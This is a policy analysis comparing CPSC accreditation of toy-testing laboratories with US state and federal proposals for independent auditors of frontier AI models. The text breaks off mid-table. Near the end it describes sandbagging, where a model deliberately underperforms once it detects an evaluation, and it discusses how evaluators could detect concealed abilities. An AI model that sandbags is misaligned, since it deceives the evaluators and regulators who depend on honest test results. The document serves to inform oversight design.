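| Fujian Berton | Jan. 2026 | Broke testing rules and hid the loss of its accreditation | Not stated, but its accreditation had been revoked |
| Shenzhen HUAK | Jan. 2026 | Passed furniture that later failed tip-over tests; had faulty procedures for infant walkers, bath seats and bassinets | Independent retesting and a review of its procedures |
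| Zhejiang RTS | Apr. 2026 | Not stated | China's accreditation body had suspended it for cause |

The dates come from the CPSC's list of inactive laboratories, and most details of the January cases come from the agency's announcement. GAO dates the first two cases to 2022, perhaps because the investigations began then.

In several of these cases, another body had acted before the CPSC did. A Chinese authority had penalized Shenzhen LCS two and a half years before the CPSC stopped accepting the laboratory's tests. Two of the January laboratories had already had their accreditation suspended or withdrawn, and the CPSC objected partly because they had not disclosed this. The HUAK case is the only one in which the CPSC's account relies on retests of products the laboratory had passed. The CPSC concluded in January that relying on any of the four laboratories posed an imminent risk of serious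 injury or death, but it did not say how many products they had tested or whether any child had been hurt.

Another lapse came to light in February 2025, when an email from Amazon prompted a CPSC official to ask China's accreditation body about a laboratory, Dongguan BST. The body replied that it no longer accredited the laboratory, and the CPSC removed it from its list of accepted laboratories the next day.

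Most laboratories leave the list for innocent reasons, such as merging, closing or no longer doing the tests. Eight, including the Danish Technological Institute, dropped off between February and May 2026 because they had not submitted or responded to the CPSC's two-yearly audit. But the agency can be slow to update the list, which companies depend on. According to the notes, one laboratory closed in the spring of 2024 and stayed on the list until September 2025.

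Seven withdrawals among some 700 laboratories could mean that nearly all are honest, or that the CPSC rarely catches dishonest ones. The agency could tell which only by checking laboratories that no one has complained about.

### The CPSC in late 2026

GAO's report repeatedly mentions the CPSC's limited resources, which may soon shrink. The CPSC funded 534 full-time positions for fiscal year 2025. The president's budget proposed 459 for 2026, and the Consumer Federation of America (2026) reports the same number in the 2027 request, with a budget of $135 million, 10 percent below the 2025 level. Both budgets would move the agency's work into the Department of Health and Human Services, and the move would require an act of Congress. The federation and 138 other groups and stakeholders wrote to congressional leaders to oppose the plan.

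In May 2025 President Donald Trump removed three of the Consumer Product Safety Commission's five commissioners, Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. A federal judge briefly reinstated them, but an appeals court upheld the removals in September 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Appeals court upholds firings of CPSC members* (2026)). The judge closed the case on November 30, citing that decision and a June Supreme Court ruling that let the president dismiss members of another commission at will (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026)). The removals matter to laboratories because the commissioners vote on whether a toy company may use its own laboratory, and they now do so knowing that the president can remove them.

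For a year, CPSC had only one commissioner, Acting Chairman Peter Feldman. Karen Sessions and Brien Lorenze took office in August and September 2026, restoring the agency's quorum, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026).

Feldman and Consumer Reports disagree sharply about how the agency is doing. Feldman points to 12 percent more port inspectors and about 70,000 products screened in 2025, up by about a tenth. In *Demand a Stronger Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2026), a petition based on the magazine's own investigation, Consumer Reports says the agency has become smaller and slower and has let important safety rules stall. Both accounts may be accurate. Feldman has said that he measures success by the unsafe products kept from consumers, not by the number of new rules, and he has moved resources to the ports. But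 more port inspectors will not close the gaps that GAO found in laboratory oversight and lead limits, because that work needs analysts and scientists.

### When the client does not choose the auditor

Toy companies choose and pay their laboratories, and no one has run an experiment to measure how much this distorts the results. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a very good experiment on this question for pollution audits, run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there with high pollution potential must have an outside auditor measure their smoke and wastewater three times a year.

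Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. This happened despite strict formal safeguards. The regulator certified the auditors and renewed the certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

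The experiment covered 473 plants and lasted two years. The researchers randomly chose about half the plants and changed four things for them:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges, unannounced, to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings.
- In the second year, they paid more to auditors whose readings matched those of the engineers.

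The other plants kept the old system, and toward the end of the second year engineers repeated readings at a sample of them too.

Under the old system, 29 percent of auditors' readings across all pollutants falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particles in smoke, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants were over the limit, but the engineers found 59 percent over it. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, where the engineers found 19 percent.

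The new system cut such false readings by about 80 percent. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants that had not hired them, so better auditors joining the experiment cannot explain the drop.

Average pollution from the plants then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual spread between readings, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up their wastewater. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain this by the way the regulator punished violations. Honest reports changed behavior where the regulator was likely to act on them, and it seldom shut down plants slightly over the limit, but usually threatened to close plants at more than ten times the limit or cut off their power.

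The researchers introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, so the bonus probably had an effect. The researchers tentatively estimate the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

A toy laboratory can't cheat as easily as a pollution auditor in Gujarat. Smoke changes from hour to hour, so a false reading is hard to disprove later, but the lead in a toy train's paint stays there and can be measured again. Many toy laboratories also belong to international companies with reputations to protect, and Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can keep auditors more honest in markets with only a few large firms. The 29 percent rate of false reports in Gujarat is therefore not a good estimate for toy tests.

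Still, the safeguards that failed in Gujarat look a lot like the ones the CPSC relies on: approval in advance, renewal every two years, and the threat of removal. American toy testing has at most a weak form of one of the four changes that worked there. The CPSC retests some products, but it chooses them by risk and does not check a random share of each laboratory's work. It could probably start random checks without new legislation. Importers now have to file where each product was tested, so the agency could retest a random sample of the toys that each laboratory has passed.

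## What do current laws and proposals require of AI evaluators, and in what order?

An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 is the only American law that will require AI developers to hire an outside auditor. Each developer can choose its own auditor, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028. California enacted two laws in September under which the state will designate or register evaluators, but neither requires developers to hire one. A New York bill and a federal bill would require both evaluation and approval of the evaluators. The New York bill would start with evaluation, and the federal bill with approval. The CPSIA also put approval first, with mandatory testing starting 90 days after the CPSC published its laboratory requirements.

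The Illinois law and the two bills share much of their vocabulary. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier AI framework is a developer's written plan for managing catastrophic risks. An "independent verification organization" (IVO), a term used in the California and congressional bills, is an evaluator that the government has designated or licensed.

| Law or proposal | Who must be evaluated | Who approves evaluators, and on what criteria | Approval rules due | Evaluation mandatory from | Power to postpone |
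|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | No one, though the Act sets conditions on competence and independence | None | Jan. 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, if later | None |
| California SB 813 (law) | No one | Government Operations Agency: expertise, conflicts of interest, independence | Jan. 1, 2028 | Not mandatory | None |
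| California AB 1405 (law) | No one | The same agency registers auditors, who pay a fee and supply information | Register due Jan. 1, 2029 | Not mandatory, but only registered auditors may sell audits from Jan. 1, 2029 | None in the official digest |
| New York S. 10373 and A. 11636 (bill, referred to committee in both chambers) | Large frontier developers | A state office: expertise, handling of conflicts of interest | July 1, 2028 | About 30 days after enactment; accredited evaluators only from Jan. 1, 2029 | None |
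| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 (bill, referred to two House committees) | "Very large" frontier developers | A federal Under Secretary: independence from the AI industry, technical qualifications | Within 180 days | Impossible before the first license | The Under Secretary may raise the size thresholds |
| White House accord of Sept. 29, 2026 | No one by law, though the accord promises outside assessment | Assessors undefined | None | No statutory duty | Not applicable |
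| Virginia HB 797 (law) | No one | No one; a commission is studying the idea | None | Not mandatory | Not applicable |

Both bills lapse if they do not pass before the current legislatures end around the new year, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them in 2027.

### Illinois: an audit by anyone the developer picks

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

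Each year the auditor checks whether the developer has met the requirements of the Act's main section, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The framework must describe how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, but the Act doesn't set the threshold. Unlike a toy company, which can't set its own lead limit, an AI developer could set lax thresholds and pass its audit by keeping to them.

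The Act sets four conditions for the auditor:

- It must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models.
- It must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase borrowed from financial auditing.
- Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other.
- The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the results.

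This is stricter on ownership than the CPSC's rules for toy laboratories, which allow a stake of less than 10 percent. Like those rules, it does not address how much of an auditor's income comes from one client.

No official checks any of this before the audit. Auditors do not apply to the state for approval, and the state keeps no list from which it could remove a bad one. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer that fails to have a proper audit, and up to $3 million for later violations, so a court might have to decide after the audit whether the auditor was competent. The Act's civil penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that wrote a false report would not owe one.

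The auditor can see whatever it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may make it read them on the premises and restrict its notes. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy that it has redacted itself. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's note for clients, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the full version. But the drafters seem to have expected that the state might obtain one, because they exempted unredacted audit reports "in the possession of" the authorities from public records requests.

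Developers have a reason to redact heavily. Cooley, another law firm, warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" by exposing gaps between a company's policies and its practice, which is largely what audits are meant to do.

Law firms disagree about when the Act takes effect. Cooley gives January 1, 2028, while DLA Piper and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) give January 1, 2027, with the audits a year later. The text fits the earlier date better, because it requires large developers, from January 2027, to file a disclosure statement with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and pay their share of the cost of administering the law. The agency will therefore have its own funding a year before the first audit is due, whereas the CPSC waited seven months for Congress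 to fund its new duties.

The Illinois schedule also can't be delayed the way the CPSIA's was. The audits are due by a calendar date, whatever the agency has published by then, and the Act gives the agency no power to postpone them. Illinois could make the schedule this certain because the Act has no approval step.

### California: approval without a duty

Governor Newsom signed SB 813, the law on IVOs, on September 9, 2026. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarizes earlier versions of the bill, which was once much stronger. In one version, the attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models, and a developer whose certified model injured someone would have been presumed in court to have taken reasonable care. A later version dropped the presumption and gave the work to a new state commission.

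The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits both the presumption and the commission. The existing Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit done to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The law also states that no one has to hire an IVO to develop or operate an AI system in the state. A developer might still hire one to reassure customers or a jury, but without the presumption it lacks the best incentive the legislature had considered.

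By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish its application requirements, designation criteria, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO. It must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest, and stays free of the assessed company's control. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but its fee may not depend on the result. The grounds for suspension or removal must include misleading audit reports, conflicts of interest, and lapses in cybersecurity.

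The law largely lets applicants choose their methods, and they propose the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they intend to use. The CPSC, by contrast, prescribes the methods. California's approach suits a field whose methods change quickly, but two IVOs with the same designation could examine the same model in quite different ways.

The law also sets no deadline for the agency to designate its first IVO, so the agency could meet every deadline it does set and still have no IVOs on its list in 2029.

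The companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more broadly. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct a "covered" audit, which SB 813 defines as an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general.

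The digest describes a registration system with fees, information that auditors must supply and rules for their conduct, but no examination of whether they are competent. This resembles a toy laboratory's registration with the CPSC without the accreditation that the CPSC also requires.

The bill's rules on auditor independence grew weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. Under the final law, an auditor may not seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it, and must turn down an audit if it has an interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. That second rule might still disqualify an auditor who recently worked for the company, but this would have to be argued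 case by case.

If they meet certain conditions, licensed accountants and their firms are exempt from some of the reporting and independence rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The large accounting firms could therefore enter this market under a regulator they already know.

The register and the ban start on the same date, so if the agency opened the register on the last permitted day, no one could lawfully sell a covered audit until the first registrations went through. The harm would be small as long as California requires no such audits, but the state may later require them. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step toward audit requirements and that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

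California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) records the agency's estimate, made for an earlier version of the bill, that running the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year.

### New York: the duty first, accreditation later

The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would add outside verification to the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier AI. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the bill in May 2026, and the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), which has the same text, followed on July 29.

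The bill would take effect 30 days after enactment or 30 days after the relevant part of the RAISE Act, whichever is later. Large developers would then have to hire a verifier every year. Until the end of 2028 they could choose almost anyone, as in Illinois, if neither side had a financial stake in the other. The state office in charge would have to adopt accreditation rules by July 1, 2028, and from January 1, 2029 only accredited verifiers would qualify.

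The early years could serve as a trial period, since the office would have the first reports to read while it wrote its rules and could see what competent verifiers did and where weak ones fell short. But a developer could commit to a friendly verifier before anyone has set a standard, and the verifier could then lobby for rules it already meets.

The bill's last step has a more serious weakness. Starting six months after the office's deadline for the rules, only accredited verifiers count. In those six months, evaluators must apply, the office must assess them, and developers must sign contracts. If the office were late or accredited no one, developers would still need an accredited verifier for their annual report, but none would exist, and the bill provides no extension. Under the CPSIA, a late notice postponed the duty to test. In New York, a late rule would leave the duty in force but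 impossible to perform, and the state would probably have to promise not to enforce it.

In other respects the New York bill is tougher than the Illinois law. The verifier reports whether the developer followed its framework, and also where the framework is too vague to check, whether the developer's redactions were lawful, and whether its public statements conflict with the findings. State officials may inspect the unredacted report. The verifier, not the developer, publishes the summary. The office could also bar people who leave a verifier from working for a frontier developer for some time, much like the rule that California dropped.

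### Congress: no license, no verifier

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, would license independent verification organizations (IVOs). Large developers would have to hire an IVO to audit them twice a year, and again whenever CAISI's director asked. An IVO could refer violations to federal or state attorneys general, and would have to if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. The system would expire after three years.

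These IVOs would have a harder job than auditors in Illinois because they would judge whether a developer's framework was adequate, as well as whether the company followed it. The draft text of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines acceptable mitigation as enough to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. An IVO might have to weigh the medicines a model could help discover against the chance that it helps someone start a pandemic. Toy laboratories don't have to weigh a toy's benefits against the risk from lead in its paint.

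On July 23, the draft's sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill instead of the full draft. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the bill as part of the same framework. The House referred it to two committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

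The FRONTIER Act changes who licenses evaluators and who needs one. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, an Under Secretary would license the IVOs, and only a "very large" developer would have to retain one, for continuing assessment. A legislative tracker's summary, PolicyRisk's *HR9925*, puts the thresholds for such a developer at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI. The draft set the threshold at $500 million in revenue, as Illinois does. A developer with $1 billion in annual revenue would need an auditor in Illinois but no IVO under the federal bill.

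Licensing rules would be due within 180 days. The bill defines an IVO as an organization that holds a license, so, as under the CPSIA, the duty cannot work until the government has approved at least one organization. The Under Secretary could also raise the size thresholds by rule, with at least 180 days' notice. An official could use this power to exempt a company from the duty by raising the threshold above that company's size, although it is not a power to postpone the duty.

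Supporters regard licensing as a way to avoid writing technical standards into law. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that the bill can adapt as capabilities and best practices change, because licensed IVOs would judge each developer's framework. Test methods written into a statute would indeed soon be out of date. But licensing leaves the judgment to private firms, and a developer that can choose among several may look for the most lenient. How rigorous the IVOs are therefore depends heavily on how strictly the Under Secretary supervises them after licensing.

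*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article on the June draft, argues that the government should license private verifiers rather than pay CAISI to run the tests because "the tests don't exist yet." Whether the field is mature enough for anyone to accredit its members is a separate and difficult question. The article also describes the strongest sanction in any of these proposals, which would let an attorney general ask a court to block a product that a verifier found too dangerous to release.

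Federal legislation could also stop the state audits before they start. The June draft would have overridden, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development of" AI models, and DLA Piper thinks this could cover the frontier laws of Illinois, California and New York. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want one national standard for audits. If Congress passed such a law in 2027, the Illinois audits might never begin, and no federal audit could take place until the Under Secretary had licensed an IVO.

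The Illinois agency can designate federal rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, provided those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those the state requires. Under this arrangement, a weak or unfinished federal system would not displace the state audit.

### The White House accord and Virginia's study

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 promises outside assessment of AI systems but does not define who the assessors are, leaving that central question to later negotiation. A company could keep such a promise by hiring either a demanding nonprofit with deep access to its models or a consultancy for a week.

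Virginia acted before the others but did the least. Its law, approved on April 8, 2026 according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), requires a joint legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effect it would have. PolicyRisk's *Joint Commission on Technology and Science; artificial intelligence; independent verification organizations* says these IVOs would assess AI models and applications against best practices for preventing personal injury and property damage, which is a wider subject than the catastrophes covered in Illinois. The commission must report to the legislature, but the law does not create any IVOs.

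### Four groups, and where they fail

So far, the texts of these measures can be sorted by whether they require evaluation, provide for an accreditor, do both or do neither. Illinois requires evaluation but provides for no accreditor. SB 813 provides for an accreditor but leaves evaluation voluntary. The accord and the Virginia study do neither.

AB 1405 fits badly because it doesn't require anyone to get an audit and has no real accreditor. But it is the only measure here that will make it illegal to sell certain audits without the state's permission, which the state will grant without testing auditors' skill.

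"Both" is the least useful of the four labels because it covers two systems that would fail in different ways. If the federal licensing office were slow, no one would be evaluated. If the New York office were slow, unaccredited verifiers would carry out evaluations until the end of 2028, after which developers could not comply with the law. The label also leaves out what the evaluator has to judge. Illinois and New York mainly want evaluators to check whether a company kept its commitments, while Congress is considering whether to have them judge if those commitments were adequate.

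Illinois audits begin on the day California's criteria for IVOs are due, so the first Illinois audits will almost certainly take place before California has designated any IVOs. In later years, a developer could hire a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit and cite the designation as evidence of competence. Illinois does not require the designation, but it may be the closest thing to accreditation that its auditors get.

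### Who pays, and who gains

In all of these laws and bills, the developer chooses its evaluator, and in those that mention fees, the developer pays. Illinois, California and New York forbid fees that depend on the result. The ban is sensible but limited, because an evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. None of these measures requires the random assignment, central payment or repeat checks used in the Gujarat experiment.

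The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, has proposed something closer to that experiment, a clearinghouse that would both accredit and fund AI evaluators. In toy testing, different parties accredit and fund the laboratories. An evaluator funded by a clearinghouse would have less to fear from an angry developer, but it would depend on the clearinghouse for both its status and its income, and would hesitate to criticize it. The clearinghouse would also need its own reliable funding. If developers could still choose evaluators from its list, they could avoid the strictest ones, so how evaluators are assigned matters about as much as who funds them.

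Assurance firms, which sell audits and certifications, are among those calling for accreditation, and they stand to profit from it. Mandatory audits bring them customers, and licensing keeps out cheaper competitors. They will also help write the rules, at least in California, where SB 813 requires the agency to consult AI auditors and IVOs as appropriate. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the June draft in Congress also offered evaluators protection from liability. The law firms that explain these statutes stand to profit too, though less, and Cooley ends its account of the Illinois Act by recommending its own services.

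The firms may still be right, since a competent evaluator would also want the state to keep out incompetent ones. But their support for accreditation in general is weak evidence that a particular scheme is good. It would be stronger evidence if they also backed rules that go against their own interests, such as random assignment, repeat checks by a rival, or a ban on taking jobs with the companies they audit.

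### The Center for Democracy and Technology's conditions

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit that works on civil liberties and technology, does not sell audits and is more cautious. In the center's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), Gueorguieva, Bogen and O'Shaughnessy accept that outside assessors could reduce conflicts of interest and notice risks that a company's own staff miss. They also stress that the work is hard, because evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intended, no one can easily predict how people will use or misuse a system, and experts disagree about which risks matter most.

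The same three authors set out eight factors they consider necessary for outside assessment to work. Their companion article, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), describes three ways a badly designed system could fail. It could miss the most consequential sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public. Their example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools. Its scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

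The first of these failures could happen in Illinois, because each developer defines the dangers its auditor will look for. An auditor that noticed a serious risk outside that developer's framework would have little reason to mention it in a compliance report.

The second failure is close to certain under Illinois's law and the bills in New York and Congress, at least for everyday harms. A chatbot that encouraged a teenager to self-harm would fall far below their threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The drafters chose that threshold deliberately, and there is a good case for starting with the worst outcomes, but people who hear "independently audited" may assume the audit covered other harms too. California's definition of an AI system is broad enough to include such chatbots, but the state doesn't require anyone to have them assessed.

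California came close to protecting companies when it considered presuming that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care. Someone injured by such a model would have had to rebut that presumption in court, even if the certifier had done poor work. The final law lets a court decide how much weight an audit deserves.

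## Can an AI evaluator be accredited the way a toy laboratory is?

An AI evaluator can be accredited only in part the way a toy laboratory is. An accreditation body could already check the evaluator's staff, finances and records, much as it checks a toy laboratory's. But it could not confirm that the evaluator measures a model's dangers correctly, because experts have not agreed on how to measure most of those dangers or on what level of each is too high.

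Writers on AI have mentioned toy laboratories since at least 2018, but only in passing. *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how other industries earn trust and noted in one sentence that children's products must be tested by a CPSC-accepted laboratory. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives toy testing one row in a table of 13 audit schemes, compiled to see what AI auditing could learn from other fields. The longest treatment, about a page on consumer products in general, is in an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). The appendix concludes that strong demand for testing eventually produces qualified testers, and that outside bodies can certify their competence. None of the three discusses whether the details of a toy laboratory's accreditation would suit an AI evaluator, so the comparison below is new analysis.

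### What a lead test has that an AI test lacks

A laboratory that measures lead in paint compares its result with a legal limit of 90 parts per million. An AI evaluator might test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a company's network, but few laws set a limit on such abilities. Brundage and colleagues found that organizations differ on what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't state their criteria for passing a model.

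Legislators could write a pass mark, but evaluators would still need a reliable way to measure a model against it. Competent chemists who follow the same procedure on the same paint should get nearly the same figure, but competent evaluators can get very different results from the same model. Its performance depends on what evaluators call the harness, which is the prompts, software tools, memory, and budget they give the model to run with. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification organizations, takes this point from guidance that OpenAI published in May 2026, and compares testing a model without a harness to crash-testing an engine instead of a car.

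An evaluator's budget alone can change the result. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network on 2 percent of independent attempts. An evaluator who pays for 10 attempts has an 82 percent chance of seeing no success (0.98¹⁰), while one who pays for 200 has a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one. The first evaluator has made no mistake and might truthfully report finding no evidence that the model can break in, but a criminal with more money could still find out that it can. The worst behavior an evaluator observes is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do.

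An AI model is also harder to retest than a toy. Anyone can buy a toy train and send it to another laboratory, and any lead in the paint will still be there. A leading AI model usually runs on its developer's computers, and the developer can change it at any time. Evaluators have had models change halfway through a test, which made their earlier results useless. Providers have also substituted weaker versions without notice during evaluations when their systems were busy.

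In principle, though, a model is a better test sample than a toy train because it is a computer file. A developer could keep an exact copy of the version the evaluator tested, along with its settings, and a second evaluator could repeat the test years later. A toy company can't retest paint it has used up. A government could require AI developers to keep such copies without waiting for the science of evaluation to advance.

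The most unusual problem is that a model may behave differently if it detects a test. Researchers call deliberate underperformance "sandbagging", for example when a model answers badly to stay below a safety threshold. Lead paint can't do this, though a dishonest toy company can send the laboratory a specially made clean sample. An inspector can catch that by buying the toy in a shop, but sandbagging could fool an evaluator even when the developer honestly supplies the exact model it sells.

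Developers can distort results too, sometimes by accident. If the evaluator's questions end up in the data used to train the next model, that model may score well without being any safer. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiding distinctive strings of text among the test questions, so that evaluators can later check whether a model has learned those strings. They also want developers to promise not to keep or train on the questions.

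### Two scope entries

The table shows the information behind the entry for lead in paint on a toy laboratory's scope (its list of accredited tests), and an attempt at the same for a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Both are illustrations, not copies of real documents.

| Field | Lead in paint | Cyberattack ability |
|---|---|---|
| Item tested | Paint and similar coatings on children's products | General-purpose AI models |
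| Property | Lead, as a percentage of the weight of the dried paint | Ability to break into computer networks, with no agreed unit |
| Method | A published CPSC procedure, CPSC-CH-E1003-09.1 | The evaluator's own set of hacking tasks |
| Equipment | Acid to dissolve the paint, and a spectrometer | A harness that the evaluator may rebuild for each model |
| Evidence that the method works | Correct readings on reference material with a known lead content | **Cannot fill in** |
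| Uncertainty of the result | A margin that the laboratory calculates | **Can fill in only for chance variation between attempts** |
| Limit | 0.009 percent | **Cannot fill in, unless the developer's own threshold counts** |

A published scope of accreditation normally names the item, the property and the method, and often the equipment. An AI evaluator could enter something for each. The lack of a standard method wouldn't prevent accreditation, because ISO/IEC 17025 allows a laboratory to use a method it has developed itself. The safety rule sets the lead limit, and a laboratory can be competent to measure lead whether that limit is 90 parts per million or 600.

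But before an accreditation body approves an in-house method, the laboratory has to validate it by showing that it is fit for its purpose. A chemist can do this with reference material whose lead content other laboratories have established, but no one has a reference model whose true hacking ability is known. An evaluator can show that its tasks are hard and its staff are skilled, but not that a model that fails the tasks would also fail when used by a determined attacker.

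The uncertainty field has the same problem. An evaluator can repeat a test to calculate how much the results vary by chance, but not how much better the model would have done with a better prompt or tool, and that error may be much larger.

Proficiency testing offers a partial remedy. In the tests that toy laboratories take part in, an organizer sends each laboratory the same material and compares their readings. For AI evaluators, an accreditation body could have researchers train several models to conceal a particular ability, then see which evaluators found it. This would distinguish evaluators who can detect concealment from those who can't, though it would not establish the true ability of any commercial model.

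An evaluator could complete every field except the limit for a much simpler test, such as a model's score on 500 fixed questions about computer security, with a fixed prompt and no tools. Two laboratories would probably agree closely on the result, but the score would be weak evidence of whether the model can break into a network. A lead reading is just as narrow, but doctors had established what lead does to children long before Congress relied on the readings. Similarly, Arnold and colleagues wrote in 2018 that one would expect mandatory outside testing in mature industries, where people are confident that meeting the requirements makes a product safer.

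### Testing a model and auditing a company

A toy laboratory tests the toy and never has to judge the company, so it doesn't ask who approved the paint or whether the factory's managers ignore complaints. Many people who write about AI evaluators want them to judge the AI company in this way, and Brundage and colleagues argue that the company as a whole is the right thing to audit.

An auditor can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the danger from a developer's systems as a whole. A developer has many models at once, including some that only its own staff use, and the public one may be the safest. The settings of the tested model may change after the test. Thieves could also copy a model and run it without the safeguards that the evaluator examined, and at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

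Parts that are safe separately may also be dangerous together. Component part testing works for lead because joining a compliant wheel to a compliant axle can't create more lead. That reasoning doesn't carry over to AI. A model that refuses to plan a crime in one conversation may help with each step if someone spreads the steps over several conversations or connects the model to software that acts on its answers.

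Fathom wants evaluators to examine the models with their own tools and warns against "an audit of a company's paperwork". That warning is fair for the Illinois audits, which mainly check whether a developer followed its own plan. But someone still has to review the minutes to find out whether managers overruled their safety staff, as well as test the model to find out whether it can write a working cyberattack. The two jobs need different skills, and accreditation bodies already use different standards for comparable jobs in other industries.

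| Job | Closest accreditation standard | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Running a fixed test on a model | ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories | Well, if the test is repeatable |
| Searching a system for weaknesses and judging how serious they are | ISO/IEC 17020, for inspection bodies | Fairly well, since it allows for professional judgment, but inspectors still need requirements to judge against |
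| Checking a developer's specific claims | ISO/IEC 17029, for validation and verification bodies | Well, if the claims are precise |
| Auditing how a company manages AI risk | ISO/IEC 42006, for bodies that certify AI management systems | Well, but the certificate covers the company's procedures, not the safety of its models |

Much of the apparatus for accrediting firms that audit AI companies already exists. An accreditation body could assess a firm's ability to check whether a developer obtained the approvals that its own policy requires before a release. The evidence is mostly documents and interviews, and the skills are close to those of auditors in other fields. But many developers' claims are too vague to check. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit of the claim "we thought about safety before deploying this system" would have little value even if the claim were true.

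### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. Each level gives the auditor more access than the one below. They describe their cost figures as loose estimates with "very high uncertainty", and they assume heavy investment for the later dates.

| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
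|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system, some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the models' inner workings, safety documents, staff in several departments | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
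| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
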